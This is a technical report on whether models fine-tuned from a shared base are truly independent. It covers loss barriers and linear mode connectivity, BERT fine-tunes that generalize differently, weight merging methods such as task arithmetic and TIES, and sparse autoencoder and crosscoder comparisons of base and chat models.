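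For each copy, researchers could calculate the relative distance from the base,

‖θ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

using 32-bit weights so that rounding doesn't hide small changes. They would also need the KL divergence from the base on ordinary text, since weights can move without much effect on behavior. Each copy would then answer the same questions in medicine, law and subjects that neither sibling had studied. The important results would be the siblings' error correlation with each other, and how often one is right when the other is wrong. The baselines would again be repeated samples from a single model and equally accurate models from different bases.

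If longer training moved the siblings' weights steadily apart but left their errors on subjects outside their training as similar as at the start, it would have produced specialists with the same general judgment. If their errors instead became about as different as those of models from different bases, without a loss of accuracy, an operator could get similarly independent models from one base by training them for longer.

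## Whether fine-tunes share a loss basin, and what that implies about their behavior

The distance between two fine-tunes' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave, so researchers also blend the two sets of weights in various proportions and test each blend. If every blend performs about as well as the original two, the fine-tunes are said to share a loss basin. Some infer that the two models also work in much the same way, which would make one a poor check on the other.

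### Measuring the barrier between two models

A model's loss, L, measures how badly it does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token or label. If two models have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the blend αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ moves along the straight line between them as α goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the same blend of the two models' losses. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, write it as

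barrier = max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.40 and model B a loss of 0.60.

| Share of model B in the blend | Loss of the blend | Interpolated loss of A and B | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.30, which is how far the halfway blend's loss rises above 0.50. Because the loss is logarithmic, the blend typically gives the correct answer about 26% less probability than a model with a loss of 0.50 would (e^−0.30 is about 0.74). Two models have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero.

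Some studies instead subtract the plain average of the two models' losses. By that method, if the loss rises in a straight line from 0.40 at one model to 0.60 at the other, the barrier is 0.10, even though no blend has a loss above that line. Results from the two methods are therefore comparable only if the two models have similar losses.

The test uses a straight line because curved paths are too easy to find. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that low-loss curves may connect most or all good solutions, including networks trained separately. They also point out that a zero barrier between two models is necessary but not sufficient for a convex basin, a low-loss region that contains every blend of its members. Saying that two connected models share a basin therefore requires a further assumption.

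Two models can behave identically even with a high loss barrier between them. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged whether its weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Halfway between these two settings, both weights are zero, so the network always returns zero.

### Where the shared-basin claim comes from

The claim grew out of experiments on image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different random order of images and different random alterations to them. They then measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the copies' weights. They counted the network as stable if the error rate rose less than two percentage points above the copies'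 average.

When Frankle and colleagues split the copies at the start of training, only a small network for reading handwritten digits was stable. For the others, error in the middle of the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But all the networks became stable fairly early in training. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, did so after 3% of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, so the team also gave the copies of two smaller networks a full training run after the split, and the results were the same. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with similar networks and found the same pattern.

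None of these networks was a fine-tune, and both copies always learned the same task. The results suggest by analogy that siblings, which split only after all of pretraining, should have no barrier between them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested this directly with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and fine-tuned on other photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. There was generally no barrier between two fine-tunes for the same task, and some blends of the two did slightly better than either one. Networks trained on these tasks from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights.

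Two fine-tunes were also closer in weights than two networks trained from scratch. The distances were 193 and 815 on photographs, though the difference was much smaller on X-rays (200 and 255). The fine-tunes made similar mistakes too. Neyshabur and colleagues counted the images that only one of two networks classified correctly, and found fewer for two fine-tunes than for a fine-tune and a network trained from scratch.

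This is evidence that siblings share errors, but it is hard to say how much of the similarity comes from the shared base. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than training from scratch, which by itself makes disagreements rarer. The siblings also learned the same task from the same images, unlike models specialized for law and medicine. Neyshabur and colleagues studied only images and noted that transfer learning works differently with text.

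### An observation restated as a theorem

Later researchers have sometimes treated this result as a general law. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) blends language models that answer immediately with siblings that reason at length first. To justify this, the paper presents a "Same-Basin Property of Fine-tuned Models" as a theorem and credits it to Neyshabur and colleagues. The theorem states that any two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, even on different tasks, stay in that model's basin. Neyshabur and colleagues reported what happened when they fine-tuned certain image classifiers on certain tasks, but they did not prove this theorem.

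Yang and colleagues then derive a corollary that all such pairs have linear mode connectivity. In their proof, they describe a basin as a connected region of low loss and argue that the line between two models inside it stays inside. That isn't true of every connected region, since a straight line between the tips of a horseshoe runs outside it. They deal with this by assuming, in parentheses, that the basin is approximately convex nearby. A convex region contains the line between any two of its points by definition, so they assume nearly all of what they conclude.

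They also infer connectivity from the models' weights, which have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. But cosine similarity compares only the two models' weights and doesn't measure the loss of a blend. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so almost any two siblings would probably score this high, whether or not a loss barrier separated them.

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that a long shared training history makes it more plausible that fine-tuned language models can be blended, but doesn't guarantee it for any given pair.

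### BERT fine-tunes that generalized differently

The best-known counterexample uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT.

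On new MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and an average pair gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. These figures imply an error correlation of at least 0.74. Each model missed about 16% of the examples, and a pair gave different labels to 6.9%, so one model was right and the other wrong on at most 6.9%. Both models must therefore have missed the same examples at least 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.74, any number of such models is equivalent to at most about 1.35 independent ones. All 100 models missed the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, although some of those arguably have wrong labels.

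McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words in the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut fails when the subject and object swap positions, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs of this kind, one of the 100 models got every answer wrong, and another got 66% right.

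So fine-tunes of the same base model can perform almost equally well on familiar questions and still give very different answers to unfamiliar ones. On two thirds of the subject-object pairs, the best of these models was right and the worst was wrong. Their MNLI scores could not have shown which model was best on these pairs, because they all fell within 1.2 points of each other.

Juneja and colleagues asked whether the models that generalized differently also lay in different basins. They took McCoy and colleagues' 100 models, fine-tuned another 100 on QQP to recognize duplicate questions, and measured the loss along the lines between models. They found little or no barrier among the five MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS, or among the five that did worst, but often a large barrier between models from different groups.

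The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. Suppose the loss along that line starts at 0.50, falls to 0.30, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.30 again and ends at 0.50. The ordinary barrier is zero, because no blend of the two models has a higher loss than the ends. The convexity gap is 0.15, because the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45 between the two low points. Grouping all the models by convexity gap produced two clusters on each task.

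| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, word overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary examples (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP with scrambled word order (F1 score) | 0.436 | 0.424 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster used sentence structure, but still got seven in ten of the overlap questions wrong. Longer training didn't bring the clusters together. On QQP, models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger cluster, while those near the center of either cluster moved further in. Juneja and colleagues also looked for a reordering of neurons that would explain the barriers, and found none.

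The evidence for basins is weaker on the other tasks. In the test with scrambled questions, the QQP clusters differed by only 0.012. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart, and it generalized best. Distance between weights also predicted how the MNLI models generalized, so Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance, rather than the barrier, might be the relevant factor.

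### RoBERTa and path dependence

Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. The RoBERTa fine-tunes did much better on the word-overlap questions and formed no clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters like BERT's may be a sign that a model could still benefit from more pretraining.

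*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses this result to make a wider argument about path dependence. Training is path-dependent if details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the examples, change what kind of model it produces. The post argues that if a model has been pretrained almost to convergence, the point where further training hardly improves it, one set of features is clearly the most useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning run uses that set and the results are alike. If the model is still far from convergence, several sets work about equally well on the training examples, and different runs may settle on different ones. Because developers stop pretraining large language models well before convergence, the post concludes that fine-tunes of these models are more likely to resemble those of BERT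 than those of RoBERTa.

If that is right, an operator could get siblings with different judgment just by changing the random seed. The post describes itself as speculative, and it misreads the RoBERTa experiment as showing no barriers between the fine-tunes. Juneja and colleagues report barriers similar in size to those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not split into two groups as the BERT models did. Another experiment the post cites supports its argument better. Later checkpoints from RoBERTa's pretraining were more likely to produce connected fine-tunes, although that study used only one pair of models for each comparison.

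Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable in language models, which is evidence against a simple link between stability and the length of pretraining. They tested stability by making two copies of a network, slightly changing the weights of one, and training both on identical data in an identical order. When the network was near the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to solutions separated by a loss barrier. Pretrained networks could withstand changes orders of magnitude larger.

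Model size may also affect how much fine-tuning runs differ. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Some of the variation in test scores comes from which questions happened to be in the test. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

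Some of BERT's path dependence probably came from the classifier researchers had to add to it. When Juneja and colleagues trained this classifier on its own before fine-tuning the whole model, the clusters largely disappeared. Chat models answer by writing text and don't need a new classifier with random weights, so their fine-tunes lack this source of divergence. But fine-tunes can also split for other reasons, since the 48 grammar models probably differed only in the order of their training examples, and one still ended up apart from the rest.

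### Large language models after reinforcement learning

Recent tests on larger models mostly find little or no barrier. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained two siblings from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter chat model, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn. They used GRPO for one and evolution strategies for the other. The evolution strategies method repeatedly makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored best.

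The evolution-strategies model ended 173 units from the starting weights and the GRPO model 1.84 units, in nearly perpendicular directions. Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no significant barrier between them. Blends of the two models often matched or outperformed them on the four tasks.

They explain this with a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights have almost no effect on the task, so the scores give no guidance there and the noise simply accumulates. Theory predicts that the squared distance after T steps is

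η²dT/N

where η is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of altered copies at each step. With η = 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies, this gives a distance of 86.6 after the first 100 steps and 173.2 after all 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all the distance is therefore what one would expect from random drift, and drift in directions that hardly affect a task can't create much of a barrier on that task.

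The drift did affect performance outside the trained tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge that wasn't part of the training, the starting model scored 77.5%, the evolution-strategies sibling 73.8%, and the GRPO sibling 78.3%. The siblings were therefore 4.5 points apart on MMLU, even though there was no barrier between them on the tasks they had both learned. The barrier test was limited, since Hoy and colleagues measured accuracy, not loss, at only five points on each line, including the two ends, and used just 200 training examples per task.

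Yang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence for connectivity than their theorem is. They blended the Instruct and Thinking versions of the same Qwen model and tested the blends on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Share of the Thinking model | Average accuracy | Responses with a separate thinking stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 0% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 85.3% | 64% |
| 70% | 89.9% | 100% |
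| 100% | 88.2% | 100% |

No blend fell more than 0.3 points below the straight line between the two accuracies, so there was practically no barrier. But the blends' behavior changed abruptly, from never using a thinking stage at 30% to always using one at 70%. Accuracy can therefore change smoothly while the way a model responds changes suddenly. In a second pair of related models, the halfway blend solved 20% of the 2024 AIME problems, about 12 points below the straight line, although its average over all five sets did not dip this way. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop could be chance.

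Longer training seems to raise the barrier. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between pairs of LoRA specialists grew with training time but stayed below 0.35, even when the specialists had trained long enough to overfit. The paper suggests that LoRA's low rank keeps them in the base model's basin. However, low rank doesn't limit how far the weights can move, so testing that explanation requires a comparison with full fine-tuning. A barrier of 0.35 also isn't negligible, because it means that the worst blend gives the correct token about 30% less probability than the average loss of the two specialists would imply.

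### Equal loss but different answers

A zero barrier doesn't guarantee that two models will agree on new questions, because the loss is an average over one set of examples. Suppose a model answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are two clues that each equal 1 or −1, and the clues agree in every training example. Model A, with weights (1, 0), uses only the first clue, and model B, with weights (0, 1), uses only the second. The two models and all their blends give the same outputs on the training examples, so the loss is constant along the line between them and the barrier is zero. But on a new question where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, model A answers yes and model B answers no.

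In MNLI, word overlap and actual meaning usually lead to the same answer, so a model might learn to use either one. Juneja and colleagues traced a curved path through weight space from a BERT fine-tune that generalized well to one that relied on word overlap. The loss on MNLI stayed nearly constant along the path, but performance on questions that test for reliance on word overlap got much worse.

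The barrier between two models can be zero even when one is much better than the other on the examples used to measure it. For example, the barrier is zero if a medical specialist has a loss of 0.2 on medical questions, a legal specialist has a loss of 2.0 on the same questions, and the loss climbs steadily from the first model to the second.

Connectivity can still be a useful clue to how models behave. Among the BERT fine-tunes, models with no barrier between them tended to generalize in the same way, and the Alignment Forum post cites work finding that image classifiers with no barrier between them tended to use the same mechanisms. But the BERT models had all learned the same task from the same examples. The sibling models in Hoy and colleagues' study, which were trained by different methods, had no barrier on their shared tasks but still diverged on general knowledge.

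A low barrier shows that blends of the two models work about as well as expected on the kind of data used to measure the barrier, so a developer has good reason to try averaging their weights. With three or more models, checking each pair isn't enough. Juneja and colleagues found that loss could be higher in the middle of a triangle of models than along its edges, even among models from the same cluster.

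For someone choosing models for a panel, the barrier is at best a quick first check. A large barrier between two siblings that learned the same task suggests that they may handle unfamiliar questions differently, but not which of them will be right. Testing McCoy and colleagues' 100 models on a few dozen sentences with the subject and object swapped would have shown directly whether they differed and which were right.

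## What it shows that fine-tuned models can be merged

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tunes into one model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. If a developer can average a legal specialist and a medical specialist into a model that does both jobs, this shows that their weights work together, but not that the two models were similar.

### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

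If θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and τ for a fine-tune's task vector, the average of fine-tunes A and B is

(θ_A + θ_B)/2 = θ₀ + (τ_A + τ_B)/2

Averaging therefore keeps half of each task vector. A more general method, task arithmetic, lets the developer choose how much to keep:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

With two models, setting λ = ½ averages their weights, and setting λ = 1 adds both full task vectors to the base. Suppose a legal model and a medical model differ from their base in three weights.

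| Weight | Base | Legal | Medical | Average (λ = ½) | Full sum (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Only the legal training changed the first weight, and averaging halves that change. Training moved the third weight in opposite directions in the two specialists, so the changes cancel for any value of λ. A popular method called TIES is designed to limit such conflicts. It drops the smallest changes, picks one direction for each weight, and combines only the changes in that direction.

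Wortsman and colleagues introduced "model soups" in 2022. They averaged the weights of models fine-tuned on the same task with different training settings, and the merged model was often more accurate and more robust than any one of them. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 models from that work, which were fine-tunes of the image model CLIP on ImageNet photographs. Many merged models did worse than the better parent on both ordinary and unusual images. Pairs did better when their task vectors pointed in similar directions, but this is partly because the merging rule moves the weights back toward the base when the task vectors point in different directions.

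Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in 2023 and used it to combine models fine-tuned for different tasks. These models are closer to specialist siblings, and merging them usually loses some of the gains from fine-tuning. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), averaging two specialists kept 75% of their gains, averaging three kept 61%, and averaging four kept 52%, while adding four full task vectors failed.

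### Why a common starting point matters

Averaging two networks makes sense only if neurons in the same position do the same job. If one network has a neuron that detects plurals followed by one that detects negation, and another network has them in reverse order, averaging produces two neurons that each half-detect both. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reports that fine-tuning largely preserves the jobs neurons took on in pretraining, so models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem.

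Siblings also tend to be close in weights. Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how far the loss of the average can exceed the average of the two losses:

loss(average) − average loss ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here K limits how sharply the loss curves. The bound guarantees that models merge well if they are close enough, but models that are far apart may also merge well, as Hoy and colleagues' two sibling models did.

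Models trained from different random weights need to be aligned before they are merged. A program matches each neuron in one network with the most similar neuron in the other, reorders them, and sometimes rescales their activations. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) tested this on small image classifiers trained on the same task. Without alignment, the averaged model's error rate was about four percentage points higher than its parents', and alignment reduced the difference to about 0.1 points. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) developed a way to align several such networks at once. A failed merge between separately trained models may therefore mean only that their neurons are in a different order.

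This kind of alignment requires matching architectures, and subtracting weights requires a common base. *MergeSE* (2026), a tool for merging programming models, accepted two fine-tunes of CodeBERT but rejected a CodeBERT fine-tune paired with a UniXcoder fine-tune. The rejected pair had the higher cosine similarity between task vectors (0.102, against 0.077), which shows that cosine similarity means little when the bases differ.

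### When merging fails

Fine-tuned models that share a base don't always merge well. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of several language models on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark, one task per copy, and then merged each model's eight copies. Averaging the Qwen2.5-14B copies lowered accuracy on movie-review sentiment only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on WNLI, a test with two possible answers, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%.

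Guessing would get about half of the WNLI questions right, so the merged model hadn't simply lost the skill. It must have given mostly reversed answers or answers the scorer didn't recognize, such as another task's labels. On recognizing duplicate questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored exactly 63.2% with all five merging methods, which suggests that the merged models gave every question the same answer. Both results look more like a problem with how the models answered than a conflict between their fine-tuned skills.

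Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRAs for Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance. The choice of tasks affected the results much more than the merging method did. The researchers attribute the failures to incompatible hidden representations, since conflicts between the weights barely correlated with the performance loss.

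They support this with a theorem that no weighted average can bring the distortion of the hidden states below Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)), where Δ is the greatest distance between the tasks' representations and d is the number of dimensions. If distortion means squared distance, this bound can't hold for every set of tasks. With two tasks, the midpoint between their representations is Δ/2 from each, which gives a distortion of Δ²/4, but the bound is almost Δ²/2 for large d. The theorem can therefore describe only the worst case, and doesn't show that any particular merge must fail.

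The base model's existing knowledge also affects how well a fine-tune's skill survives merging. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define a LoRA's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen others. They trained a separate LoRA on Wikipedia text for each of 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong. This corrected 639 of the answers. The corrections survived merging more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its most probable wrong one.

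Dilution is a likely reason. Suppose the base model scores the right answer one point below a wrong one, and a LoRA raises the right answer's score by four. If averaging with another LoRA halves the increase to two, the right answer still scores higher. If it had started three points behind, the full LoRA would have corrected the error but the average wouldn't.

Rahamim and colleagues found the same pattern for 81 Mistral-7B LoRAs, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. That result is harder to interpret, because a merge that completely erased a LoRA's effect would still score well wherever the base model was already accurate. The factual questions avoid this problem because the base model got all of them wrong. The results on those questions suggest that merging best preserves answers the base model was already close to getting right, so high mergeability may indicate that fine-tuning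 added little.

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability belongs mainly to the individual LoRA, because the most mergeable ones merged well with any partner. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They merged 190 pairs of CLIP fine-tunes for 20 image tasks using five methods, and tried to predict the results from 28 measures of each pair. The best predictors differed between methods, but merges were consistently worse when the parents' gradients (the directions in which further training would push them) were far apart. The correlation between predicted and actual results on unfamiliar tasks was 0.45 to 0.70. Both teams could be right about their own experiments, because LoRAs that each correct one unrelated fact have little overlap to cause interference, while fine-tunes for whole image tasks may make conflicting changes to the same parts of a network.

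To test how conflict affects merging, Gilestro taught pairs of parent language models opposite ways to follow an ambiguous instruction. When told to sort a list but not in which direction, the two parents sorted it in opposite orders. At full conflict, the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25 on the disputed function, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. Parents trained on unrelated skills merged without harm.

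Merging two LoRAs can lose accuracy compared with sending each task to the parent trained on it. Across 39 pairs, this merge penalty had a rank correlation of 0.45 with how often the parents disagreed on the same questions. Its correlation with the similarity of the parents' task vectors was only 0.03 once Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflicting. Before that, the correlation was 0.60, but the parents with conflicting training had also seen the same prompts, which makes task vectors similar.

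A difference in response style can be enough to make a merge fail. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) combined a model that answers immediately with one that reasons at length, to let users switch between the two modes. The merged model kept only one of them. Merging preserved both modes when each parent had been trained on a mixture of the two objectives.

### How long to train before merging

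Researchers disagree on whether training specialist models for longer makes them harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that it does. Training image specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their own average accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0%, but lowered the accuracy of most merges by about three points. Longer training also raised language specialists' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered merged accuracy by at least 2.4 points with every merging method.

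*Are we Merging the Right Models?* found that how long specialists should train before being merged depends on the merging method. It combined LoRA specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, other languages and safety, built on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Averaging generally worked best with specialists that had stopped training before the point where each did best on held-out data, and TIES with specialists that had trained well past it.

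For mathematics with the largest model, averaging the specialists scored 64.8% when they had a quarter of the usual training and 20.3% when they had five times the usual amount. The base model scored 61.6%. With TIES, accuracy rose from 60.3% at a quarter of the usual training to 66.7% at three times the usual amount. The paper recommends long training with TIES or a related method, but its best average scores for the two larger models were higher with task arithmetic than with TIES (43.7% against 39.5%, and 62.3% against 59.8%).

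In Gilestro's experiments, even simple merges of language specialists improved from 0.76 to 0.95 when the specialists trained on unrelated tasks for 12 epochs instead of one. The studies differ in their models, tasks, LoRA ranks and learning rates, so there is probably no single best amount of training.

Gilestro concludes that merges fail because of conflict, not divergence alone, but another of his experiments complicates this. Three lines of Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tunes learned the same six skills in different orders, one per generation. When the lines were merged with each other every generation, accuracy eventually fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Teaching two skills with conflicting answer formats earlier or later didn't change when the collapse came. The timing may have depended on how long the LoRAs had been trained or how many skills they held, but the experiment couldn't separate the two.

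### Same mistakes, opposite mistakes

Models that merge well may still judge differently. Merging helps combine skills only if the parents have different knowledge, and *Darwin Family* (2026) reports little benefit when they had very similar abilities and error patterns. Gilestro merged three LoRA specialists built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the result scored 0.87 overall, compared with 0.81 for the best parent. The specialists could not have complemented each other if their answers had been identical.

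In his image classifiers, two networks from the same base each learned classes that the other lacked and forgot the other's classes. Each scored about 0.50 alone, but the network made by averaging them scored 0.955. One network was right almost exactly where the other was wrong, so their error correlation must have been close to −1. Two identical copies of a model also merge perfectly, with an error correlation of 1, so a successful merge doesn't show whether two models make the same errors.

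Failed merges are just as ambiguous.

| | Average works | Average fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes | Two identical copies | A model and a copy with its neurons reordered |
| Different mistakes | Classifiers that know different classes | Classifiers taught conflicting labels |

Two sibling models could have the same knowledge and the same gaps but merge badly because one answers "yes" or "no" and the other answers "1" or "2". An operator who saw the merge fail could mistake this difference in formatting for independent judgment.

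### Testing mergeability as a measure of divergence

The merge penalty could still be a rough measure of how far siblings have diverged, if it turned out to track their error correlation in practice. But it also depends on the merging method. The same overtrained Qwen specialists look incompatible when merged by averaging but fairly compatible when merged with TIES.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* comes closest to measuring merging and errors together. It reports that as the specialists overfitted, the variance of their predictions and the covariance of their errors both rose. This doesn't show whether their error correlation rose, because correlation is covariance divided by variance. If the variance went from 1 to 4 and the covariance from 0.5 to 1, the correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

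A proper test would use many pairs of siblings from one base and vary shared data, conflicting instructions and training length separately, as in Gilestro's 39 pairs. All the models would answer in the same format, so that no merge fails because of mismatched labels. Researchers would merge each pair by several methods, choosing λ on questions outside the test set (*Altair-Nidhogg* chose some of its settings on the test questions, which inflates its results). They would then measure how strongly the parents' errors correlate on new questions, both in their specialties and in subjects neither was trained on.

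To be useful, the merge penalty would have to predict error correlation in pairs left out of the analysis, even among equally accurate models. It would also have to do so more cheaply than asking the parents directly, which seems unlikely. If two models each miss a share e of the questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share s, their error correlation is

ρ = 1 − s/(2e(1 − e))

If two siblings each miss 30% of questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20%, this gives 1 − 0.20/0.42, or about 0.52. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough for a reasonable estimate, and no merging is needed. The calculation also works for models from different bases, whereas merging can't be tested on models with different architectures because their weights can't be averaged.

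## Which features and circuits of the base model survive fine-tuning

Merging tests whether two siblings' weights work together, but it doesn't show how either model computes its answers. Researchers study that by comparing the models' features and circuits, and they mostly find that fine-tuned models still use those of the base model. But each method of comparison can miss real changes, and one has also wrongly identified features as new when the base model already had them.

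### Applying the base model's dictionary to a chat model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, often many thousands of them, and approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and each f is the strength of one feature. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token. If a dictionary trained on a base model also describes a chat model's activations well, the two models probably use much the same features.

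Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, studied the middle layer of Mistral-7B and its chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations with a dictionary's approximation of them and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text.

| Activations in the chat model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.70 |
| Rebuilt from the chat model's own dictionary | 1.78 |
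| Rebuilt from the base model's dictionary | 1.80 |
| Replaced with zeros | 10.37 |

Measured by loss, the base model's dictionary worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own, and Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. But loss understates the difference. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the chat dictionary, and used more features per token (126 against 101).

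Kissane and colleagues also left out the less than 1% of activations that were unusually large, mostly at the token that marks the start of a text and at line breaks, because the dictionaries reconstructed these poorly in the model they weren't trained on. The dictionaries failed to transfer on Gemma v1 2B, where the chat model's weights are unusually far from the base model's. A developer therefore can't assume every fine-tune keeps its base's features in the same directions.

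A base model's dictionary has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created. Training a second dictionary on the chat model and looking for unmatched entries doesn't solve this, because dictionaries also differ between training runs. Paulo and Belrose found that large SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features (cited in Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*). In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tune the base model's dictionary, which lets them track how each entry changes.

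Models can also have similar features without sharing any weights. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved dictionaries between models of different sizes and found that small and large models represent text in very similar ways. They first had to fit a mapping from one model's activations to the other's, whereas Mistral's base dictionary worked on the chat model without one. Siblings therefore share the directions, but language models in general may share some of what those directions represent.

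### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two models at once. For each token, feature j has one strength, fⱼ, which applies to both models, and two directions, one for each model:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If a feature matters only in the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

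Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖))

A value of 0.5 means the lengths are equal, 1 means the feature belongs only to the chat model, and 0 means it belongs only to the base model. If the length is 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, the value is 0.75.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, training a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, leaving about 99% specific to neither. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models. A few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

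Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things, which is a reason to doubt that each one represents a concept learned in fine-tuning. They couldn't interpret most of these features, and they call the results preliminary.

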